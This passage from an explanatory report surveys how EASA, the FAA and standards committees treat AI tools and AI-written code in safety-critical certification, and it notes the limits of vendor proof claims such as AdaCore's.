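The clearest statement by late 2026 came from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA (2026) wrote that AI-based tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This position is close to the existing rule for conventional tools. But EASA was writing about AI tools in general, and did not discuss code or define full verification.

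Most of EASA's detailed guidance covers AI used in aviation operations, such as a system that detects runway obstacles. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft that extends this guidance to more kinds of AI and to advanced automation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide presentation by an EASA representative, lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of work for 2024 to 2027.

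The FAA's 2017 circular does not mention AI, so an agent presumably falls under the same tool rules as any other program. The FAA also sponsored *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), which develops safety arguments for a hypothetical neural network that helps keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line. According to the report, existing standards may not be adequate for such systems. The report is not FAA policy, and the main difficulty it addresses does not arise with C code that an agent wrote, because that code is ordinary software that people can read, test and prove things about.

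For cars and industrial systems, standards committees are doing the relevant work, but their drafts are not statements by regulators. *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, and the draft ISO 22440. The draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which could eventually apply to coding agents. The slides also list ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard on AI planned for publication at the end of 2026.

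Researchers and vendors have gone further than the regulators. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei and Zhu (2026) argue that AI-written code with little review cannot be certified under any of the three standards. They built a system that formally verifies a model's Java code and returns any problems to the model. They describe the resulting evidence as only a step toward certification.

AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, published in November 2026, promotes GNAT Foundry, a product that combines AI-written code with proofs in SPARK, a form of Ada designed for verification. AdaCore advertises that the product "proves every line", but the value of a proof depends on what it proves. A SPARK proof may establish that a function meets a full specification, or only that it cannot fail with a run-time error such as an overflow. A certifier would need to know which,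 and would still expect the evidence that proofs don't provide.

Certified products that contain AI-written code are hard to find in public sources. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because manufacturers seldom publish their certification records.
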